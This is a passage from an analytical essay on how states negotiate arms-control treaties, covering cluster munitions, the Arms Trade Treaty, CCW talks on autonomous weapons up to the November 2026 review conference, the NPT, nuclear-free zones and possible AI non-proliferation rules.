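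The Dublin rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The chair never called a vote, but every delegation knew it could be outvoted, which gave objectors a reason to settle. On 28 May 2008 Britain, which had wanted to keep two types of cluster munition, agreed to give up both. Two days later, 18 months after Støre's announcement, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It entered into force on 1 August 2010.

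Members had to make concessions to their own armed forces, however. The definition leaves out weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is heavy, can detect and strike a single target, and has devices to destroy or deactivate itself. Several European armies had shells of this kind.

Allies of the United States had a harder problem, because their officers might serve under American command, or call for an American air strike, and then face prosecution at home if the aircraft dropped cluster bombs. Article 21 therefore allows members to "engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might use the weapon. A member must still try to discourage non-members from using it. It may not use cluster munitions itself, or expressly request them when the choice of munition is exclusively its own. This means an officer can ask for air support from an ally that may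 respond with cluster bombs, as long as the ally chooses the munition.

The clause made it possible for Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia to join, but it also let governments interpret their duties narrowly. Canada's 2014 law allows Canadian officers on exchange with a non-member's forces to direct operations that may involve cluster munitions. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's delegation during the negotiations, left the foreign ministry over the planned law and campaigned against it.

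Members have otherwise kept their main promise. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. The record is much poorer among states outside the treaty. Russia has used cluster munitions in Ukraine since February 2022, Ukraine has used them too, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in July 2023.

The CCW talks continued after Norway left them. In 2011 the United States, backed by Russia, China, India and Israel, supported a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. American officials said it would cover more than two million of their own weapons. About 50 states, most of them members of the new convention, rejected the protocol because it would have made later models look lawful. This time smaller states used the veto, protecting the stronger norm but giving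 up a rule that might have removed a large part of the American stockpile.

Lithuania was the first country to leave the convention. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and its membership ended on 6 March 2025, shortly before Lithuania also moved to leave the landmine treaty. The government argued that cluster munitions would help a small army stop a large Russian attack. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the convention. Article 21 already allowed Lithuanian troops to fight beside Americans who used cluster munitions. But Lithuania wanted to use them itself, and no clause on joint operations could allow that.

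### Passing the Arms Trade Treaty by vote

The Arms Trade Treaty regulates international sales of conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. A member may not approve a transfer if it knows the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, it must assess the risk of serious abuses and refuse if that risk is overriding.

Seven governments (Argentina, Australia, Britain, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan and Kenya) proposed an arms trade treaty to the General Assembly in 2006. The United States cast the only vote against starting work. In 2009 the Obama administration dropped the American objection on condition that the treaty conference decide by consensus. The supporters accepted because they wanted the world's largest arms exporter in the talks.

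This condition nearly ended the project. A first conference broke up in July 2012 after the United States asked for more time. At the second, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text on 28 March 2013, so the conference could not adopt it. However, under the Assembly resolution that set up the conference, the chair had to report back as soon as possible after it closed, which allowed supporters to put the text to a vote in the Assembly. On 2 April, the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. The same three states voted against, and Russia, China and India abstained. The treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014.

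The Arms Trade Treaty's membership includes more of the states that matter than either weapons ban does. Seven members were among the ten largest arms exporters in 2020–24, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute: France, China, Germany, Italy, Britain, Spain and South Korea. Together they supplied about 35% of the world's arms exports, while the United States alone supplied 43%. The United States signed the treaty in 2013, but the Trump administration told the UN in 2019 that it would not ratify. Russia never signed, and Israel signed but has not ratified.

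China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, seven years after abstaining in the vote to adopt it. The United States had abandoned the treaty the year before, so China could present itself as the more responsible power while giving up little. Its membership shows that a great power can join a treaty that others adopted by vote. It is much less clear that joining changed what China sells. Other members, including Britain and France, continued to supply arms to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen and argued that the treaty allowed them to.

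The Assembly's vote also left in place the concessions that supporters had made to exporters when the treaty still needed consensus and exporters could veto it. The treaty applies fewer controls to ammunition than to weapons, as Washington had wanted.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Israel's Harpy, for example, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source. In Ukraine, drones that can find a target after jamming cuts their radio link have made the question of regulation more urgent.

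Campaigners, some of them veterans of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, launched the coalition Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. The next month Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, asked states to pause development of autonomous weapons. CCW members agreed in November 2013 to discuss them and held their first meeting in May 2014. A formal expert group began work in 2017 and adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. The principles required no army to change its practices, because they only affirmed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

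Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want two sets of rules. The first would prohibit weapons whose effects a user cannot predict or control, and many supporters want it to prohibit weapons that target people as well. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where, for how long and against what targets they can operate. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed this structure since 2021.

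Russia argues that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The United States prefers voluntary standards, some of which it has promoted through summits on military AI. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them as systems that a human cannot stop once they start, and few weapons being built fit that definition. India, Israel, South Korea and Turkey, which all have large drone or robotics programmes, have also been wary of binding rules.

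With the CCW moving slowly, Austria led a parallel effort in the General Assembly. The table gives the votes in the First Committee, where all UN members consider disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all UN members |
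| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW complete elements of an instrument |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations" |

Support for the resolutions barely changed in four years, although the request became more demanding. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* describes the 2024 resolution as the first to bring all states into talks on the subject. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows that the 2025 text still left negotiations for the future.

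When the full Assembly confirmed the 2024 resolution, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). All five moved to leave or suspend the landmine treaty in 2025. China, India, Israel and Turkey also abstained. The United States supported the 2024 resolution but changed sides under Trump. In October 2026 it voted no with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

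Meanwhile, in 2023, the CCW's members told its expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which postponed the question of whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft text over three years. By early September 2026, 76 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its members.

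The group agreed on a version on 5 September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards treaty talks. American and Russian delegates had already removed or softened widely supported provisions. One person familiar with the talks described this to the *Washington Post* as "death by a thousand paper cuts".

### The review conference of November 2026

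The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, due to run in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, was to decide what came next. Two plans had been proposed. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, both within 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years, with a draft protocol in 2028.

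Before anyone could debate either plan, Russia objected to the agenda. It wanted to let observers speak only at the end of each day and to allow any member to cut that time short. Its main target was the European Union, an observer since 1995 that had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The same dispute had kept two smaller CCW meetings from adopting an agenda the week before. Delegates got around the veto by talking informally in private.

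Support for a treaty was broad. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, urged delegates in a video message to include "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign announced a count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. Automated Decision Research's higher figure of 130 includes every state, inside or outside the CCW, that has expressed general support for a binding instrument since monitoring began.

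Opposition to binding rules went beyond Russia and the United States. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany asked for an "international instrument" without specifying that it should be binding. The governments with the most to lose from a treaty could therefore let Russia do much of the objecting in public.

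*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft mandate weakened through the last night. On Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates could explain. The treaty's supporters then made several concessions, first accepting a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions and then leaving the instrument's legal status open. At about two in the morning, the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

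On 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and report in 2028. States will decide only then whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or voluntary guidance, and any one of them will be able to block the choice. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions in the final hours, and a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing.

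Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward". In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Thöni said the next stage should work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can regulate. The Swiss view has some merit, because the 2023 mandate covered only elements of an instrument and this one covers the instrument itself. But the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Stop Killer Robots had said beforehand that states should reject anything less than a protocol, but the treaty's supporters accepted less.

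### The same support under different voting rules

The CCW's decision rule explains much of the result. The table shows what the 98 states that the campaign counted could have adopted elsewhere, assuming that all of them belong to the CCW and would vote for a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The General Assembly figures use the worst case, in which all 95 other members vote against.

| Decision rule | States needed | Result with 98 in favour |
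|---|---|---|
| CCW consensus | No objection from any of 128 | Fails |
| Two-thirds of CCW members | 86 | Passes with 12 to spare |
| Two-thirds of the General Assembly | 129 | Fails by 31 |
| Simple majority of the General Assembly | 97 | Passes with one to spare |
| Two-thirds in stand-alone talks among the 98 | 66 | Passes easily |

The CCW decides by consensus, so Russia's objection would have blocked the mandate even if the other 127 members had supported it. Under a two-thirds voting rule, the 98 supporters, 77% of the members, would have been enough to adopt it.

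The result in the Assembly depends heavily on how many states abstain. Ninety-eight votes in favour are enough for a two-thirds majority if no more than 49 states vote against, and only five did so in October. If the 130 states that have at some point endorsed a binding instrument all voted in favour and every other UN member voted against, they would have one vote more than a two-thirds majority requires.

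These totals are less reliable than they look. The right count may be the 70 CCW members that had agreed to negotiate on the existing text, which is a simple majority of the CCW but 16 short of two-thirds. The 163 votes in October were for a resolution that asked the CCW to act, and some of the governments that voted for it value the CCW because it protects them from being outvoted. France, for instance, might support a request for negotiations in Geneva but oppose a rival conference in New York.

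A stand-alone process avoids most of the vote counting, because the participants set their own threshold and the states that object are not there. Norway started with 46 governments and needed only 30 ratifications for its cluster munitions treaty to take effect. A process on autonomous weapons could begin with twice as many supporters and still include almost none of the states that lead in making them.

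### Should supporters leave the CCW?

Løvold, who reports on the talks for Lex International's newsletter, concludes that states serious about regulating AI weapons will have to do so elsewhere. Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, had already urged Norway to prepare a parallel process modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Canada's landmine process took fourteen months from invitation to signed treaty, and Norway's cluster munition process took about two years. The CCW has spent more than twelve years on autonomous weapons, and the mandate it reached does not include the word "negotiate".

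Supporters of leaving the CCW also expect a clearer rule. In Geneva they gave up the terms "protocol", "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in return for two more years of meetings, and they will face the same veto in 2028. Among like-minded states, they could write the prohibition first and then ask others to join. The great powers' presence in the CCW has not given other members any influence over them so far, so it is unclear what supporters would lose by leaving.

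Governments that want to stay in the CCW argue that a treaty without the main developers might have little effect on the battlefield. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and Russia and Ukraine are both using drones with growing autonomy. When Norway left the CCW, it could hope to attract Britain, France and Germany, which had large stocks of cluster munitions to destroy. In 2026 all three wanted something softer on autonomous weapons than the strongest supporters of a treaty did. They could change their minds, as Britain did in the last week of the Dublin negotiations on cluster munitions, but militaries were finding those weapons less attractive by then, whereas they are finding autonomous drones more so.

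A stand-alone ban is also difficult because autonomous weapons are hard to identify. An inspector can find a cluster bomb in a depot, but a drone that needs a pilot today may attack by itself after a software update, and investigators looking at the wreckage may be unable to tell which mode it was in. That would make its use harder to stigmatize, because stigma depends on showing who used the weapon. NATO members would almost certainly ask for their own version of Article 21 so that they could fight beside American units, and such a clause would be harder to apply when allies share software and targeting data as well as airspace.

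Another argument for staying in the CCW is that a modest rule that great powers accept may sometimes protect more people than a strong one that they ignore. The CCW's 1996 landmine protocol, for example, still binds the United States. But the CCW would first have to produce such a rule, and in November Russia would not agree even to the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

The General Assembly offers a compromise between the two positions. It could call a conference open to every state and let a two-thirds majority adopt the treaty. The United States and Russia could take part but not block adoption. They might still refuse to join, although China's late entry into the Arms Trade Treaty suggests that refusal need not last. This route would be slower than an Oslo-style process and would probably produce a weaker text, because a larger number of sceptical states would vote on it.

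Supporters could keep working on the CCW instrument in Geneva until 2028 while asking the Assembly now to schedule a conference for 2029, to be held if the CCW has not adopted a binding protocol by then. With a fixed date, states that rely on delay would gain less from it. The plan would succeed only if enough of the 163 governments voted for a conference that the United States and Russia oppose, which would be politically much harder than any vote they have cast so far.

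Governments seeking rules on frontier AI have not yet committed to a forum where any state can block them. They may well want consensus at first, because the United States and China are unlikely to attend talks in which others can outvote them. The Arms Trade Treaty's supporters accepted consensus for the same reason. They could recover from the veto in 2013 because the resolution that set up their conference already provided for its outcome to go back to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could decide.

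## Bringing the great powers in: the Irish proposal and nuclear-free zones

Canada and Norway got strong treaties by going ahead without the largest military powers. Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, wanted to include those powers from the start. In 1958 he proposed that states with nuclear weapons stop passing them to others and that all other states promise not to acquire them. Ten years later the United States and the Soviet Union presented a treaty based on that exchange as their own. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) now covers nearly every country, including the United States, Russia and China. Those three joined largely because it requires much less of them than of everyone else.

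### Four years of redrafting

Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons in 1958, and France was close to its first test. Aiken thought general disarmament might take generations, so he looked for a smaller step. He warned the UN that a small state or a revolutionary group with one bomb could set off a world war.

Ireland was well placed to make the case. As a neutral democracy and former colony, it appealed to the new states of Asia and Africa, and its anti-communism reassured Americans. Even so, some Irish opposition politicians thought that "a tiny country" should leave such matters to the great powers, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*.

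The main obstacle to the Irish proposal was NATO. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, European allies doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend theirs. To reassure them, it planned to store nuclear warheads in Europe and train allied forces to use them. American diplomats feared that critics would describe this as spreading nuclear weapons. The State Department called the proposal "potentially dangerous" and listed six reasons to oppose it, according to *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*.

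Aiken withdrew his first draft but asked for a separate vote on one paragraph, which stated only that more nuclear powers would increase tension and make disarmament harder. No state voted against it. He then brought back a revised proposal every year. The table follows the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll's account in Lottaz and Iwama's *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*.

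| Year | What Ireland proposed | Result | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Recognise the danger (one paragraph) | 37–0, 44 abstentions in committee | The United States and most allies |
| 1959 | Refer the question to a ten-nation disarmament committee | 66–0, 13 abstentions in committee | The Soviet bloc, France |
| 1960 | Temporary, voluntary pledges | 68–0, 26 abstentions | The United States, many NATO members |
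| 1961 | A permanent international agreement | Acclamation, without a vote | France, reluctantly, let it pass |

Aiken made concessions early. In 1959 he assured Washington that it could keep its weapons on allied territory if the host countries did not make their own. He counted France as a nuclear power before it had tested a bomb, and he added inspection to the list of questions for study because the Americans had complained that it was missing. Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, reluctantly concluded that the United States could not oppose the result. A year later the Americans abstained again because the new draft went further, and Britain abstained with them, although it had helped with the wording.

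In 1961 the Irish proposal nearly failed over one phrase. The previous year's resolution had asked nuclear powers not to relinquish control of their weapons. Ronan (1961), the Irish delegate, reported to Dublin in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that the new draft would have had them promise "not to give" weapons to others. A State Department telegram records Britain's objection that this was incompatible with NATO's arrangements, under which American weapons were kept on allied bases but stayed under American control. Ireland went back to wording about control. The United States could then tell its allies that the resolution allowed existing deployments, and the Soviet Union could hope that it ruled out a West German bomb.

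President Kennedy's new administration was more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons than Eisenhower's had been. Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, urged West Germany, Italy, Belgium and other allies with doubts to support the Irish resolution. France still planned to abstain, so the Irish delegation suggested adopting the text by acclamation. The General Assembly adopted it as Resolution 1665 on 4 December 1961, with no recorded dissent.

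### Why Washington and Moscow wanted a treaty

The negotiations moved to an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States wanted Ireland to join. Aiken declined because his ministry was short of staff and had no disarmament section, and because he thought the nuclear powers had to settle the terms between themselves. Bunn notes in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that the Americans based their first draft treaty on the Irish resolution.

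Moscow wanted a treaty mainly to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany. *Fighting Proliferation* traces the original demand for an agreement to American plans to transfer weapons to Germany and NATO. The chief dispute was over the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several countries. The Soviet Union insisted that any treaty prohibit the fleet, and the United States refused to sign one that did.

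China broke the deadlock by testing a nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. In January 1965 a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, advised President Johnson to make stopping the spread of nuclear weapons a priority. Support for the Multilateral Force faded in Europe, eventually even in West Germany, its main backer there. Washington gradually dropped the plan and instead gave its allies a group in which to consult on nuclear planning. Moscow accepted that American weapons already in Europe could stay. In August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical draft treaties.

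The deal helped both of them manage their allies as well as their rivals. It also protected their lead. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, a cutoff that included China and France but excluded every later nuclear power.

### What the other states obtained, and what they paid

Under the 1967 drafts of the treaty, non-nuclear states would give up nuclear weapons and receive little in return, and disarmament appeared only in the preamble. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) documents the amendments that Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, presented that September. The superpowers put much of their substance into the treaty. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises cooperation in developing it. Article VI requires members to "pursue negotiations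 in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. Sweden successfully pressed for the words "at an early date" and for regular conferences to review whether members were keeping their promises.

India, Sweden and others had wanted the treaty itself to include concrete steps, such as an end to nuclear tests or to the production of material for bombs, but it did not. The treaty also contained no promise by the nuclear powers never to use their weapons against members that had none.

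The obligations are therefore unequal. Non-nuclear members must open their nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the five recognised nuclear powers need not. The duty to negotiate in "good faith" has no deadline, and no one can enforce it. Ireland's deputy prime minister, Seán MacEntee, had foreseen much of this criticism in January 1961, when he questioned how the Irish plan would affect national sovereignty and equality between states.

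The world's nuclear arsenals kept growing for almost two decades after 1968, to about 70,000 warheads. They have since fallen to about 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made deals with each other outside the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built their own weapons.

The treaty has a better record on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. The NPT was not the only cause, because American security guarantees reassured many allies and American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. But the treaty's inspections and clear legal promise gave the United States something to enforce. On the four tests, the treaty has done well with most members that gave up nuclear weapons and poorly with the states that kept them.

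States now regularly complain about disarmament at NPT review conferences. The latest conference, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 and was the third in a row that failed to agree on a document. Diplomats told Arms Control Today (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*) that the United States had insisted on criticising Iran. Iran refused to accept the criticism and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Inter Press Service reported that the final draft had already weakened much of the language on the nuclear powers' obligations. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the five powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks as well as the Iran war.

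Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons still suits the great powers. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and "preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". Their declaration, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no promise to disarm. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders announced no arms control talks and set no timetable for the dialogue.

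### How much credit Ireland deserves

O'Driscoll describes Aiken as a catalyst who gave governments a workable outline and persuaded them to support it. But he also finds that Rusk's backing was indispensable in 1961 and that the last steps depended on the superpowers. Other scholars give small states a minor part. In "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the treaty worked much like a cartel, with the two superpowers cooperating to keep other states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

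The strongest evidence for Irish influence is that Ireland changed the American vote in 1959, when the United States did not yet want a non-proliferation treaty. American officials supported Aiken's mild resolution because they feared the alternatives would be worse. After 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have sought a treaty without Ireland's help. Ireland's contribution was to have the central bargain ready, in words that both countries had already accepted and that the non-aligned states did not regard as imposed by the superpowers.

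### Latin America's zone and its protocols

Mexico took a different approach, asking the nuclear powers to respect a rule that Latin American countries had written for themselves. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had shown the region's governments that a nuclear war could start there over weapons they did not control. Six months later, the presidents of Mexico, Brazil, Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador called for a nuclear-free zone in Latin America. The Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles chaired the negotiations, which produced the Treaty of Tlatelolco in February 1967.

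Members may not make, test, acquire or host nuclear weapons. Outside powers cannot join the treaty itself, but they can sign one or both of its protocols:

- **Protocol I** is for states that control territory in the region, such as France and the Netherlands. They agree to keep that territory free of nuclear weapons.
- **Protocol II** is for the nuclear powers. They promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.

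This arrangement gave the nuclear powers a specific promise to make without giving them votes on the treaty. Normally the treaty would take effect only after every state in the region and all the relevant outside powers had ratified, but any member could waive those conditions for itself, so Latin American states did not have to wait for the nuclear powers. Mexico and others used the waiver, and the zone began operating in the late 1960s. Brazil and Argentina, which both had ambitious nuclear programmes, stayed outside the treaty's full obligations until 1994.

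All five nuclear powers had ratified Protocol II by 1979. They gave up little by doing so, because none of them relied on Latin America as a base and the United States attached a statement that ships and aircraft carrying nuclear weapons could still pass through. The promise has been tested once, in the 1982 Falklands War. Britain admitted in 2003 that some of the warships it sent had carried nuclear depth charges, but maintained that the weapons never entered the islands' territorial waters.

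### Southeast Asia's unsigned protocol

Southeast Asian states copied the model in the 1995 Treaty of Bangkok, which took effect in 1997. By 2025, no nuclear power had signed the treaty's protocol, although several had signed the protocols of other zones (The Diplomat, *Can the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone Bring China and the US*, 2025).

The Southeast Asian zone would restrict the great powers much more. It includes continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and the protocol prohibits using nuclear weapons from inside the zone as well as against its members. An American submarine in those waters could not lawfully fire a nuclear weapon at a target elsewhere. China claims much of the same sea. NTI's *Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)* attributes the delay largely to American and French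 objections to the promise not to use nuclear weapons and to the treaty's definitions.

A signing planned for 2012 fell through after France, Russia and Britain prepared reservations that would limit what they were accepting. In 2016 all five powers said they were ready to sign "at the soonest possible time", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). In July 2025 Malaysia's foreign minister announced that China and Russia had agreed to sign and that the United States was reviewing the treaty (Bernama, *China, Russia to Sign SEANWFZ Treaty, United States Reviewing*, 2025).

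Southeast Asian leaders were still inviting nuclear powers to sign at their summit in May 2026. They would welcome any that promised in writing beforehand to sign without reservations, according to The Philippine Herald's *Leaders Call For ‘Safe, Secure’ Use Of Nuclear Energy In Southeast Asian*. Latin American states had tolerated the American statement on transit and obtained five ratifications. The Southeast Asian states want a stronger promise, which no nuclear power has made so far.

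### AI rules that the leaders might adopt

The NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco required of the great powers only what they already wanted or could easily give up, and put most of the restraint on other states. Each treaty also gained momentum from a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis started the Latin American talks, and the Irish text already existed when China tested a nuclear weapon.

A rule against spreading dangerous AI capabilities comes closest to this pattern. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. In the same interview, he called it "of utmost importance" that America keep its lead over China (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A non-proliferation rule would allow Washington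 to pursue both aims.

Smaller states could draft such a rule now. If independent testers found that a model gave substantial help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids, its developer might have to protect the weights from theft and withhold them from public release. Other states would agree not to host stolen copies and to report attempts to obtain them. The great powers would need this cooperation because a copied model can run on suitable computers in any country. Chan notes in *AI risks from non-state actors* that the public can already use very capable models cheaply, and Brookings, in its discussion of the problem, asks whether coordination between Washington and Beijing would be enough.

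However, the interests of the two leaders overlap less than those of the superpowers did in 1967. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models and that China is using open models to win friends abroad. A strict limit on releases would hurt China's strategy more than America's. The drafters might have to set the threshold above the capabilities of models already in circulation, or offer China something in return, as the United States did for the Soviet Union when it gave up the Multilateral Force.

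The leading AI powers would be much less willing to accept limits on their own models. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Trump resisted curbs when Xi Jinping called for AI safeguards at the White House in September 2026. The two governments did agree on a channel for discussing AI safety. A July paper from the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. Americans who believe this will see any limit on American models as helping China, whoever proposes it.

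One partial exception is the November 2026 agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side explained how this would work. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the earlier American and Chinese pledge on nuclear weapons as a restraint that each side wanted for its own reasons. The great powers may therefore accept limits that they would have chosen anyway.

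Timing is also a problem. Aiken's proposal took ten years to become a treaty, including almost four after the Chinese test. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. Drafting a text before a crisis would save time, but the NPT's history suggests agreement could still take years afterwards.

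### Would the bargain lock in the leaders' advantage?

Critics of a non-proliferation approach object that it would make the American and Chinese lead permanent. Under the NPT, other states were at least promised peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for giving up the bomb. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an AI treaty, describes this access to nuclear power as compensation.

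An equivalent promise for AI would be harder to design. A power station can generate electricity without giving its owner a bomb, though some of the same technology serves both purposes. But the AI model that helps a criminal find flaws in a hospital's software is the same one the hospital needs to fix them. A state that gave up such models would lose a defence and a commercial opportunity, and depend on the leaders for access. Washington showed in June 2026 that it could withdraw that access overnight. The bargain would also not cover any danger from the leaders' own training runs, so it would fail the fourth test on that danger.

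Supporters can reply that an unfair rule may still make everyone safer. A world with nine nuclear powers is less dangerous than one with 25, even for the states that agreed not to build nuclear weapons. If a few companies can build a model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon, a small country benefits from limiting the number of such models, even if it never owns one.

Smaller states would do better to accept the bargain only on stricter terms than in 1968. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. That gave non-nuclear states one strong opportunity to demand disarmament. In 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for further promises, including work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The 2015 review conference failed over that issue.

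An AI agreement could instead expire after five years unless American and Chinese developers had opened their most capable models to outside testing. The American and Chinese governments would resist such a clause. Smaller states could insist on it only if those governments needed their help to stop dangerous models from spreading, and the smaller states would have to insist before signing, as Mexico and Sweden did.

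## Going ahead without the states that hold the weapon: the nuclear ban and the Moon Agreement

Under the NPT, most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for a promise of disarmament that the nuclear powers have not kept. In the 2010s, a large group of these states wrote a ban themselves, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). It has 75 members, none of which has nuclear weapons. Similarly, the Moon Agreement of 1979 set terms for sharing the Moon's resources before anyone could mine them, but the countries most likely to mine them never joined. Critics call both treaties hollow. They are the most discouraging precedents for smaller states that want rules on AI, but some of the reasons for their weakness may not apply to AI.

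### From the Oslo conference to a treaty

The campaign for a nuclear ban copied the method of the landmine campaign. Governments had mostly discussed nuclear weapons in terms of strategy, and campaigners wanted them to discuss what the weapons do to people. In March 2013 Norway hosted a conference on that subject in Oslo, which 127 governments attended. Relief experts told them that no state or international body could cope with the immediate aftermath of a nuclear explosion in a populated area. Mexico hosted a second conference in February 2014, and Austria hosted a third in Vienna that December, which 158 governments attended. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises stayed away from the first two, but the United States and Britain attended the third.

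Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria pledged to help fill this "legal gap", and more than 120 states later endorsed the pledge. After the 2015 NPT review conference failed, supporters took the idea to the UN General Assembly. A working group in Geneva recommended negotiations in August 2016, and the First Committee voted on them that October.

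Both sides lobbied hard before the vote. *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026), a campaigner's memoir published by the international doctors' movement IPPNW, describes how activists divided the world's countries among themselves and asked each delegate for a meeting. The United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote no, because a ban could delegitimise the nuclear deterrence they relied on. The committee approved the negotiations by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions.

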